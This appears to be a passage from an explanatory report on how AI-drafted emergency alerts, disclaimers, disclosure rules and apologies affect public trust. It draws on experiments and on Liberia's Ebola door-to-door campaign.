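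A more detailed warning can lower trust. In the November 2026 paper *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues describe an experiment with 500 American adults. Of these, 116 saw only the usual one-line disclaimer at the bottom of a simulated chatbot. The other 384 first went through a series of cards, each of which described a risk, gave an example of a bad health answer and explained what was wrong with it. Some read about general risks of language models, and others about risks specific to health. Half of the card designs also explained how the models work. Everyone then read the same five health conversations and answered questions about trust.

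People who saw the cards trusted AI less for health information (2.73 out of 5, compared with 3.13, or 0.45 standard deviations lower). Health-specific cards lowered trust more than general ones did. Explaining how the models work had no clear effect. The cards also shifted people's preferences from AI towards ordinary web search for medical questions and help living with a condition, but not for companionship or healthy lifestyle advice.

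The researchers had hoped the cards would also make people more confident about when to rely on AI. Confidence was 3.85 out of 5 with the cards and 3.97 without them, a difference that could be due to chance. Only people who already understood AI fairly well seemed to gain confidence. In their written comments, many participants said they would verify important information, but few said what they would check or how.

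The experiment cannot show whether the one-line disclaimer has any effect, because the comparison group also had a disclaimer. It also measured attitudes rather than whether people accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones. Few residents would work through a set of cards while a fire was approaching.

When most of a chatbot's answers are right, a warning that lowers trust in all of them can do more harm than good. Suppose a chatbot gives 95 right answers and 5 wrong ones, and people follow 80% of both. If a warning cuts that to 70%, people follow on average 0.5 fewer wrong answers and 9.5 fewer right ones. The warning is worthwhile only if following a wrong answer does more than 19 times as much harm as following a right one does good. A useful warning has to help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment with 400 people in which a disclaimer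 and two other measures reduced overreliance in some settings but generally failed to help people make this distinction.

### Percentages, colours and "I'm not sure"

A system can also display a confidence level. In a 2025 experiment at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, Kellij and Kerstholt showed 606 people a video of a first responder asking a chatbot about a building fire. Participants imagined being the responder and said how likely they were to send in a team, wait for help or do nothing.

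One third of participants got no information about the chatbot's reliability. Another third learned beforehand that it was right about 75% of the time. The rest learned this too and saw parts of its answers in dark blue, meaning about 75% certain, or light blue, meaning about 25% certain. Within each third, about half saw a chatbot that used human-like language and the others saw one that wrote like a machine.

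Average trust ranged from 4.71 to 4.97 out of 7 across the six groups, and neither the reliability information nor the style of language had a significant overall effect on trust or on the choice of action. Trust was very slightly higher in the groups with no reliability information. One reason for the lack of a significant effect may be that many people missed the information. Only 51% of those who had received the percentage, and 62% of those who had also seen the colours, said afterwards that they had received any reliability information. Among people who used the human-like chatbot, those who had received the information also remembered fewer facts about the fire.

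The participants watched someone else's conversation in a professional's role, so a resident asking about their own street might react differently. Still, the result seems to conflict with the finding that stating the chance of a freeze improved decisions about salting roads. The reason may be that a 30% chance of freezing distinguishes tonight from other nights, while a 75% accuracy rate attached to every answer doesn't help anyone identify which answers are wrong.

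Kellij and Kerstholt cite research in which "I'm not sure, but..." lowered people's confidence in a system, while "It's not clear, but..." did not seem to. In an evacuation, naming the unknown fact and a safe course of action is more useful than either phrase. For example, an alert could read, "The county has not confirmed that Canyon Road is open. Take Highway 12."

### The disclosure dilemma

Labeling a correct alert as AI-written may make some people doubt it, as most of the experiments on labels suggest. If an authority hides its use of AI and a reporter finds out, people may see the authority as dishonest.

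Whether labeling AI-written alerts preserves more compliance than hiding the AI depends on the chance of exposure, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a label lowers compliance by 1 percentage point on each of 20 alerts, or 20 points in total. Hiding the AI has no effect unless someone exposes it after the tenth alert, in which case compliance falls by 10 points on each of the remaining ten, or 100 points in total. Hiding it then loses less compliance on average only if the chance of exposure is below 20%. Exposure is most likely just after an error, when people ask who wrote the message and the authority can least withstand a further loss of trust. Hiding the AI is also open to the objection that a public body should not mislead people about its methods, whatever the odds.

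The dilemma is less severe when an official has actually checked the text. A county can publish a standing policy saying that AI helps draft and translate its alerts and that a named officer approves each one. The alerts themselves can then cover only the danger and what to do. A chatbot needs an on-screen label because nobody approves its answers. Ayvazyan and colleagues report that students in Spain who discussed the late warnings in Valencia broadly agreed that someone must be accountable for such messages. One student said that if ChatGPT alone had written them, nobody would really be at fault except whoever wrote the prompt.

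### Laws and official guidance

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, most of which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires that people be told when they are dealing with a chatbot, unless this is obvious. An organisation that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must also disclose that AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. An evacuation alert that meets both conditions needs no label, but an AI translation that nobody has checked probably does.

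The Act also classes AI as high-risk if it evaluates emergency calls or decides whom police, firefighters and ambulances help first. Such systems will need human oversight, record-keeping and evidence of accuracy. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027. The category does not mention tools that only write public alerts.

Memorandum M-25-21, issued by the White House budget office in April 2025, gave US federal agencies a year to put minimum safeguards on "high-impact" AI, including testing before use, continued monitoring, trained operators and human oversight. AI is high-impact if its output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect, for example, health or safety. Unchecked AI translation of tornado warnings could arguably qualify. The memorandum binds federal agencies such as the National Weather Service, but not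 the counties that issue most evacuation orders.

The World Health Organization's nonbinding guidance on large multi-modal models, published in January 2024, warns of automation bias. It recommends independent audits after release when governments or companies deploy such models on a large scale.

Many countries issue alerts in the Common Alerting Protocol, a standard digital format. It has fields for the language, the expiry time, whether a message is real or a test, and which earlier message an update or cancellation replaces. A chatbot that read those fields would avoid some of the errors described above. The format has no standard field to state that AI wrote the text.

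Courts may hold an organisation responsible for AI errors whatever its disclaimer says. Blanchard and colleagues note that in the Air Canada case, the tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was a separate entity, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the website.

### An evacuation message in three languages

In a hypothetical county, the fire chief decides at 6:00 p.m. to evacuate the Mill Creek area. The duty officer opens a template that translators put into Spanish and Chinese last winter and local speakers of both languages tested. It needs only the area, the road to take, the shelter and the time of the next update. The English version reads: "Pine County Sheriff: Wildfire near Mill Creek. Leave now. Take Highway 12 north to Lincoln High School. Next update 7:00 p.m."

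Meanwhile, a second officer has written down the area and route from the chief's map and phoned the school to confirm that it is open. At 6:03 she checks the draft against her notes, and they match. The English and Spanish versions go to phones, and the Chinese version goes through the county's text service. No AI has written anything yet, so no translation check delays the most urgent instruction.

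The chief wants people with horses to use a different road, but the template has no line for them. At 6:04 a language model drafts "If you are towing a trailer, take Mill Road" and translates it into Spanish. The Spanish-speaking reader on call sees only the translation. When asked what she would do, she says she would look for "Camino del Molino". The model has translated the road's name, so it doesn't match any sign. The officer restores "Mill Road" in the Spanish and sends both additions at 6:09.

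The Chinese-speaking reader does not answer her phone, so the sentence remains unchecked. Chinese readers already have the main order, so the officer leaves the sentence out and sends the number of an interpreter line instead.

Each message has a reference number and an expiry time of 7:15. The county's chatbot now answers questions about the fire only by quoting the current order and linking to it. At 6:40 the school fills up. The officer changes the shelter in all three templates, his colleague confirms the new address by phone, and the system sends the new order to replace the old one. It also posts a correction in the 31 chatbot conversations that quoted the school's address. The next morning, staff add every road name in the county to a list that the translation software must leave unchanged.

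## How can an authority win back trust after an error?

Some errors will get past any safeguards, and the authority then needs people to believe its next message. The best field evidence on recovery comes from Liberia, where the government won back some trust in the middle of the Ebola epidemic. Few authorities have started from a worse position, because most people in Monrovia already called the government corrupt, though this also means it was not recovering from a single mistake.

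### Liberia's door-to-door campaign

In June 2014 Liberia's health ministry began sending its own staff from house to house to explain Ebola. Many residents refused to listen, and some turned violent. One rumour was that the government was sending strangers to poison wells. A social worker for the Monrovia city government told Tsai and colleagues that officials tried three times without success before asking residents to talk to their neighbours.

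The government recruited volunteers through market notices, radio and word of mouth. It trained them for a day or two and gave them T-shirts or badges. Each volunteer covered a few blocks near home and explained the symptoms, the rules and where to get care. The volunteers meant to visit every household but missed many. By December, 40% of the people in the Monrovia survey said a government health worker had visited them.

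Tsai and colleagues compared people who had received a visit with people in the same neighbourhood who had not, adjusting for age, education, income and other characteristics.

| Answer in the survey | Difference among people visited |
|---|---|
| Trusted the health ministry | +9 points |
| Called the ministry corrupt | −8 points |
| Thought the ministry capable of good health care | +1 point (could be chance) |
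| Supported burial by government teams | +26 points |
| Supported cremation of suspected Ebola victims | +11 points |
| Supported the curfew | +10 points |
| Had attended a banned gathering in the past two weeks | −10 points |
| Had broken the curfew | −1 point (could be chance) |

People who had received a visit scored 15 points higher on a 100-point scale that combined support for each of the contested policies. Only 23% of all respondents had broken the ban on gatherings, so a ten-point difference in that rate is large. People visited by charities knew more about Ebola, but these visits were not strongly associated with compliance.

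### Did the visits cause the difference?

The comparison is fair only if the volunteers missed households at random. Organisers said the volunteers did not single out any kind of household. The people they reached included more men, but had voted much like their neighbours in the 2011 election.

A simpler problem is that people who obeyed the ban on gatherings were more likely to be at home when a volunteer knocked. That could produce the same ten-point difference even if the visits had no effect. To check this, Tsai and colleagues interviewed 610 of the same people again in March 2015. Those who had broken the ban in December were about as likely as others to have received a visit since then, which suggests that being at home was not the explanation. However, that result had a margin of error of about ten points either way.

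Between the first and second interviews, trust in the health ministry rose by 10 points more among people visited that winter than among the rest, though the statistical evidence for this is weak. The researchers could not make the same comparison for gatherings, because the government had lifted the ban.

Respondents reported both the visits and their own compliance, and nobody checked either. The survey asked about visits by "government health workers" without separating volunteers from officials, and only 30% of those visited had known the workers beforehand. The claim that volunteers succeeded where officials had failed therefore rests on interviews and the order of events. By the time the volunteers took over, many residents had also seen people die of the disease.

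Trust also recovered among people who received no visit. Between December and March, as new cases became rare, the share of them who thought the ministry capable of good health care rose by 20 percentage points, and their general trust in government rose by 7 points on a 100-point scale. Some of this rise may be due to the switch from face-to-face to telephone interviews. But it suggests that people judged the ministry's competence by whether the epidemic was ending, while the volunteers' visits mainly changed people's minds about its motives. Polio vaccination in America also recovered from the Cutter incident as cases fell.

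### Messengers who can be held to account

Tsai and colleagues attribute the campaign's success to source accountability, meaning the audience's ability to watch a messenger and punish that messenger for being wrong. Trust in familiar people explains it less well, because most residents had not known the volunteers who visited, and some greeted them with insults or stones.

The researchers interviewed about 80 people in 40 neighbourhoods. Many residents had suspected the volunteers of taking money to spread the disease or to cover for the government. One volunteer pointed to his own poverty, asking, "would I still be wearing slippers?" His neighbours could see that he had not grown rich. Other volunteers handed out their phone numbers, wrote them on walls or walked doubters to their own front doors. A volunteer who does this is easy to find and punish if the advice turns out to be false,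 so residents have a reason to think the volunteer believes it.

Some volunteers had spent weeks going door to door for a local charity in West Point, the settlement that soldiers had sealed off in August. When they put on health ministry vests in October, residents accused them of bringing Ebola and tried to throw water on them. The volunteers then wore the charity's T-shirt three days a week and the ministry's vest on the other four, so people could see that the same team was doing the same work.

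This account is persuasive, but it comes mostly from people who took part in the outreach and may have misjudged why it worked. Regular visits might have been enough without any threat of punishment. Volunteers also took people's objections seriously. One wrote down residents' reasons for believing the rumours and asked the head of the Ebola response for facts to answer them.

### What remained after the epidemic

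Arthur, Horng and colleagues (2022), in *Community trust of government and non-governmental organizations during the 2014-16 Ebola epidemic*, asked 1,433 people in three Liberian towns to recall how much they had trusted the government to protect their health at five points in the epidemic. In Tubmanburg, which had the most cases, the odds of a higher trust rating were 40% lower in the summer of 2014 than before Ebola arrived, and still 27% lower in early 2015, as the last cases occurred. In the two towns with no reported cases, trust at the end was not clearly different from its starting level.

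Trust in Tubmanburg had reached its lowest point before the West Point quarantine and did not fall further after it. This counts against the quarantine having caused a national collapse of trust, although Tubmanburg is some distance from Monrovia. People who had known someone with Ebola recalled less trust in the government. But these findings rely on memory, because the interviews took place in 2018, about three years after the epidemic. Arthur and colleagues think strong feelings had probably faded by then, in which case the real fall was larger than people recalled.

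The same team held nine discussion groups in those towns for *The lasting influence of Ebola* (Arthur, Horng and colleagues, 2023). Most of the 72 participants distrusted the government, often because they believed officials had stolen relief money. Some still denied that Ebola had been real. Yet many had kept washing their hands with chlorinated water as they had learned to do during the epidemic, so protective habits can last even when people distrust the government that promoted them.

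### Survivors and clinics in Sierra Leone

Some people changed their minds about the Ebola response because of what they saw happen to patients. *Trust, and distrust, of Ebola Treatment Centers* (Richards, Mokuwa and colleagues, 2019) reports discussions with 50 people about a Red Cross centre that opened near the town of Kenema in September 2014. Many local people thought nobody came back from it alive. That began to change in mid-October, when the first survivors went home and the radio reported it. By December the centre was giving patients phones, and some families learned how a relative was doing from a cook or other employee they knew.

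One survivor said that "what I heard is not what I saw". But survivors had trouble persuading others to share this trust, and some neighbours accused them of taking money from foreigners to pretend they had been ill. More than half of the participants had worked at the centre, so the study probably overstates how favourable opinion was.

*Contextualizing Risk Perception and Trust in the Community-Based Response to Ebola* (Ali, Wells and Rose, 2021) describes a similar change in Liberia. A man interviewed in one community said he was the first to embrace a survivor who had come home. When his neighbours saw that he did not fall ill, they began to approach the survivor too.

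Authorities can also build trust before they need it, and the evidence for this comes from a randomised trial. *Building Resilient Health Systems* (Christensen, Dube and colleagues, 2021) examines two programmes at government clinics in Sierra Leone, both of which ended about a year before Ebola arrived. The researchers had randomly divided 254 clinics into three groups. In the first, staff and residents received a scorecard comparing their clinic with the district average, discussed it separately, and then met to exchange complaints and agree on a plan. Progress was checked at three follow-up meetings. Clinics in the second group competed for public awards, and those in the third had neither programme.

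During the epidemic, areas with either programme reported 62% more suspected and confirmed Ebola cases than areas with neither. *Building Resilient Health Systems*, a summary by the poverty research network J-PAL, attributes this to patients being more willing to report symptoms, not to more infections. Deaths fell from about one for every four reported cases to one in ten, but only where residents and staff had held meetings. More reporting alone would lower that ratio, because it adds milder cases and people who turn out not to have Ebola. But it cannot explain the whole fall, because at these rates a rise from 100 reports to 162 would still mean a drop from 25 deaths to about 16.

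The clinics' care may have improved along with their reputation, so the trial does not isolate the effect of trust. It also tested building trust before a crisis rather than restoring it after an error. A health department that holds its first public meeting only after its chatbot has misled people has missed the chance to do what these clinics did.

### When does an apology help?

After an error, officials have to decide whether to apologise. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, students judged a job applicant accused of either incompetence or dishonesty. They trusted her more after an apology than after a denial when the accusation was incompetence, but a denial worked better when it was dishonesty.

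An apology confirms that the person was dishonest, while a denial leaves some doubt. Fuoli and co-authors note that research on corporate crises has generally favoured apology, but in these experiments on individuals, apologising sometimes did harm.

The finding does not justify denying a real deception. In the second experiment, when an inquiry later confirmed the accusation, trust recovered better after an apology than after a denial. The truth about a government's actions often comes out through emails, logs and witnesses. Most AI errors are failures of competence, and a prompt apology for them is honest and likely to help.

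*Promises and lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006) measured how well trust recovered in a game played for money. In each round, a participant received $6 and could keep it or pass it to a partner. Passing tripled the money to $18, and the partner decided how much to give back. The researchers controlled the partner, who returned nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in every later round. Before the first two rounds, half of the participants received messages saying the partner would return a substantial amount.

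Trust recovered after a run of fair rounds when the partner had been selfish but had not lied. It never fully recovered when the partner had also lied, even if the partner apologised, promised to change and then behaved well. Both groups had faced the same selfish partner, so the false messages caused the difference. A promise to change sped up recovery, but worked less well after a lie.

This game lasted only a few rounds between strangers, so it can't show that "never" holds over years. Liberia's government also regained some trust among people who had thought it was lying about Ebola. Still, the experiment suggests that false reassurance can do more lasting damage than the error it is meant to cover. If a county says it has fixed its chatbot when it has only added a warning notice, residents who get another wrong answer will have reason to doubt the county's honesty as well as the chatbot.

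Compensation is a third option. Schweitzer and colleagues cite a game in which apologies and offers of penance both restored cooperation. A county that orders a needless evacuation could pay people's motel bills. That might improve compliance with the next order even if it didn't increase trust, because a family that couldn't afford the motel last time has a practical reason to stay home.

### Why corrected claims keep influencing people

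People can remember a correction and still reason from the false claim. In an experiment published in 1994, the psychologists Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert gave people reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said the closet had been empty. Many readers recalled the correction but still blamed paint and gas when asked what had caused the explosions. Fewer did so when the correction came with another explanation, such as evidence of arson.

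One reason people keep using a false claim after a bare correction is that the claim still explains what they saw, such as smoke, and the correction offers no other explanation. They may also remember a familiar claim without the correction that followed it. In an emergency, many people will also have seen the false message and missed the correction.

The message that Ebola had no cure lingered in this way. A survivor told Richards and colleagues that he was afraid to take the drugs the treatment centre gave him because he had heard there were no drugs for the disease. The staff were offering supportive care, not a cure, but nobody seems to have explained this to him in time.

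A correction should say what is true and why the earlier message was wrong. Suppose a town's AI-drafted alert says that a chemical has contaminated the tap water, but the test result came from another town. "Disregard the earlier alert" would leave residents unsure whether their water is safe. A better correction would be "Your water is safe to drink. The earlier alert used a test result from Ashford." If the error could endanger people within minutes, the authority should give the right instruction first and apologize later.

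Whether a correction works also depends on who sends it. Tsai and colleagues cite an American study in which parents who opposed vaccines became less willing to vaccinate after reading official information that vaccines do not cause autism. This reaction may be unusual, but a resident who suspects the county of lying can take its correction as another lie. The correction may then have to come from a doctor or a local volunteer.

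### Apologies from chatbots

Many chatbots apologise within seconds whenever a user complains. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) showed 162 people conversations in which a chatbot gave a wrong reservation time, invented an academic reference or suggested careers based on a gender stereotype. They then asked participants which of two apologies they preferred, each followed by the same corrected answer.

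The rote apology was just "I'm sorry". The explanatory one added a cause, such as a mistake about time zones. The empathic one mentioned the effect on the user, such as confusion over the booking.

People preferred explanatory apologies overall, and this preference was clear for the wrong reservation time. They preferred empathetic ones after the biased career advice. No kind of apology had a clear lead for the invented reference. The rote apology came last overall, but many of those who chose it liked its brevity, which would matter more to someone evacuating from a fire.

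Explanations can also sound like excuses. When participants rejected an explanatory apology, about 12% said it made excuses or shifted the blame. This was a particular problem in the bias case, where the chatbot blamed stereotypes in its training data.

The experiment measured which apology people liked, not whether it restored trust. It had no version without an apology, and in every conversation the chatbot corrected itself and the fictional user was satisfied. A real chatbot may apologise and then give another wrong answer. Participants were more willing to trust a chatbot again after it gave a wrong reservation time than after it invented a reference, which is a reason to worry about invented sources in health advice.

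Research on robots gives a rough idea of whether such apologies work. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) reports that apologizing and explaining the mistake is among the most effective ways for a robot to regain trust, and that people trust a robot more if it tries to fix the problem, even imperfectly. But *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes mixed results. In some experiments, no method restored trust to its original level, possibly because the robots kept making mistakes and left no time for recovery. In a simulated building evacuation, whether people followed a robot after its mistake depended partly on when it tried to repair their trust.

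According to *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), apologies, explanations and promises all become less effective as a robot's errors accumulate, and a broken promise lowers trust more sharply than simpler kinds of repair. A health department should therefore never promise that its chatbot will make no more mistakes. A chatbot that gives 2,000 answers a day with an error rate of 0.5% would make about ten mistakes a day. The department could instead promise that a nurse will check a sample of answers every morning, which is a promise it can keep.

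### Who answers for a model's mistake?

A chatbot cannot offer source accountability because it has no neighbours to watch it, no house to point to, and nothing to lose when its advice is wrong. When Ashktorab and colleagues asked participants how far chatbots were responsible for their actions, the most common explanation was that chatbots were only programs. About 31% pointed to the people behind the chatbots.

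For an official message, those people include the company that built the model, the contractor who adapted it, the official who bought it and the officer who approved the text. Each can plausibly blame another. Residents can hold someone to account only if the authority names that person before anything goes wrong. A named officer in the county who answers questions at a public meeting resembles the Liberian volunteers more than a distant supplier does. But the volunteers risked their standing among people they saw every day, which few officials do.

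The evidence is mixed on whether blaming the AI would protect the authority. *When Robots Say No* cites an experiment in which trust recovered most when a robot blamed outside causes for its failure. The earlier finding that people think less badly of a brand when an algorithm is at fault also suggests that blaming the AI could help. But *WSM-Aware HRI* cites research in which a robot's apology that accepted the blame worked better than denial, which in some conditions did worse than no repair. Ashktorab and colleagues also cite evidence that admitting an internal fault preserves trust better than shifting blame.

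None of these experiments tested an authority that blames its own software after an emergency. When a robot blames a blocked corridor, the cause is outside its control, but a county chooses its chatbot and decides how much to check it. Blaming the AI may briefly reduce anger, but reporters will ask who approved the message. If nobody read it, residents may think the county was hiding its own negligence, and start to see an honest failure of competence as a failure of integrity.

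The experiments on spillover suggest that blaming AI in general could also reduce trust in neighbouring counties' systems. The county can explain the technical cause without using it as an excuse: "Our translation software changed the name of the road. We sent the message without having a Spanish speaker check it, and that was our mistake." If the supplier hid a known fault, the county should say so, but it still has to explain why its own checks did not catch the error.
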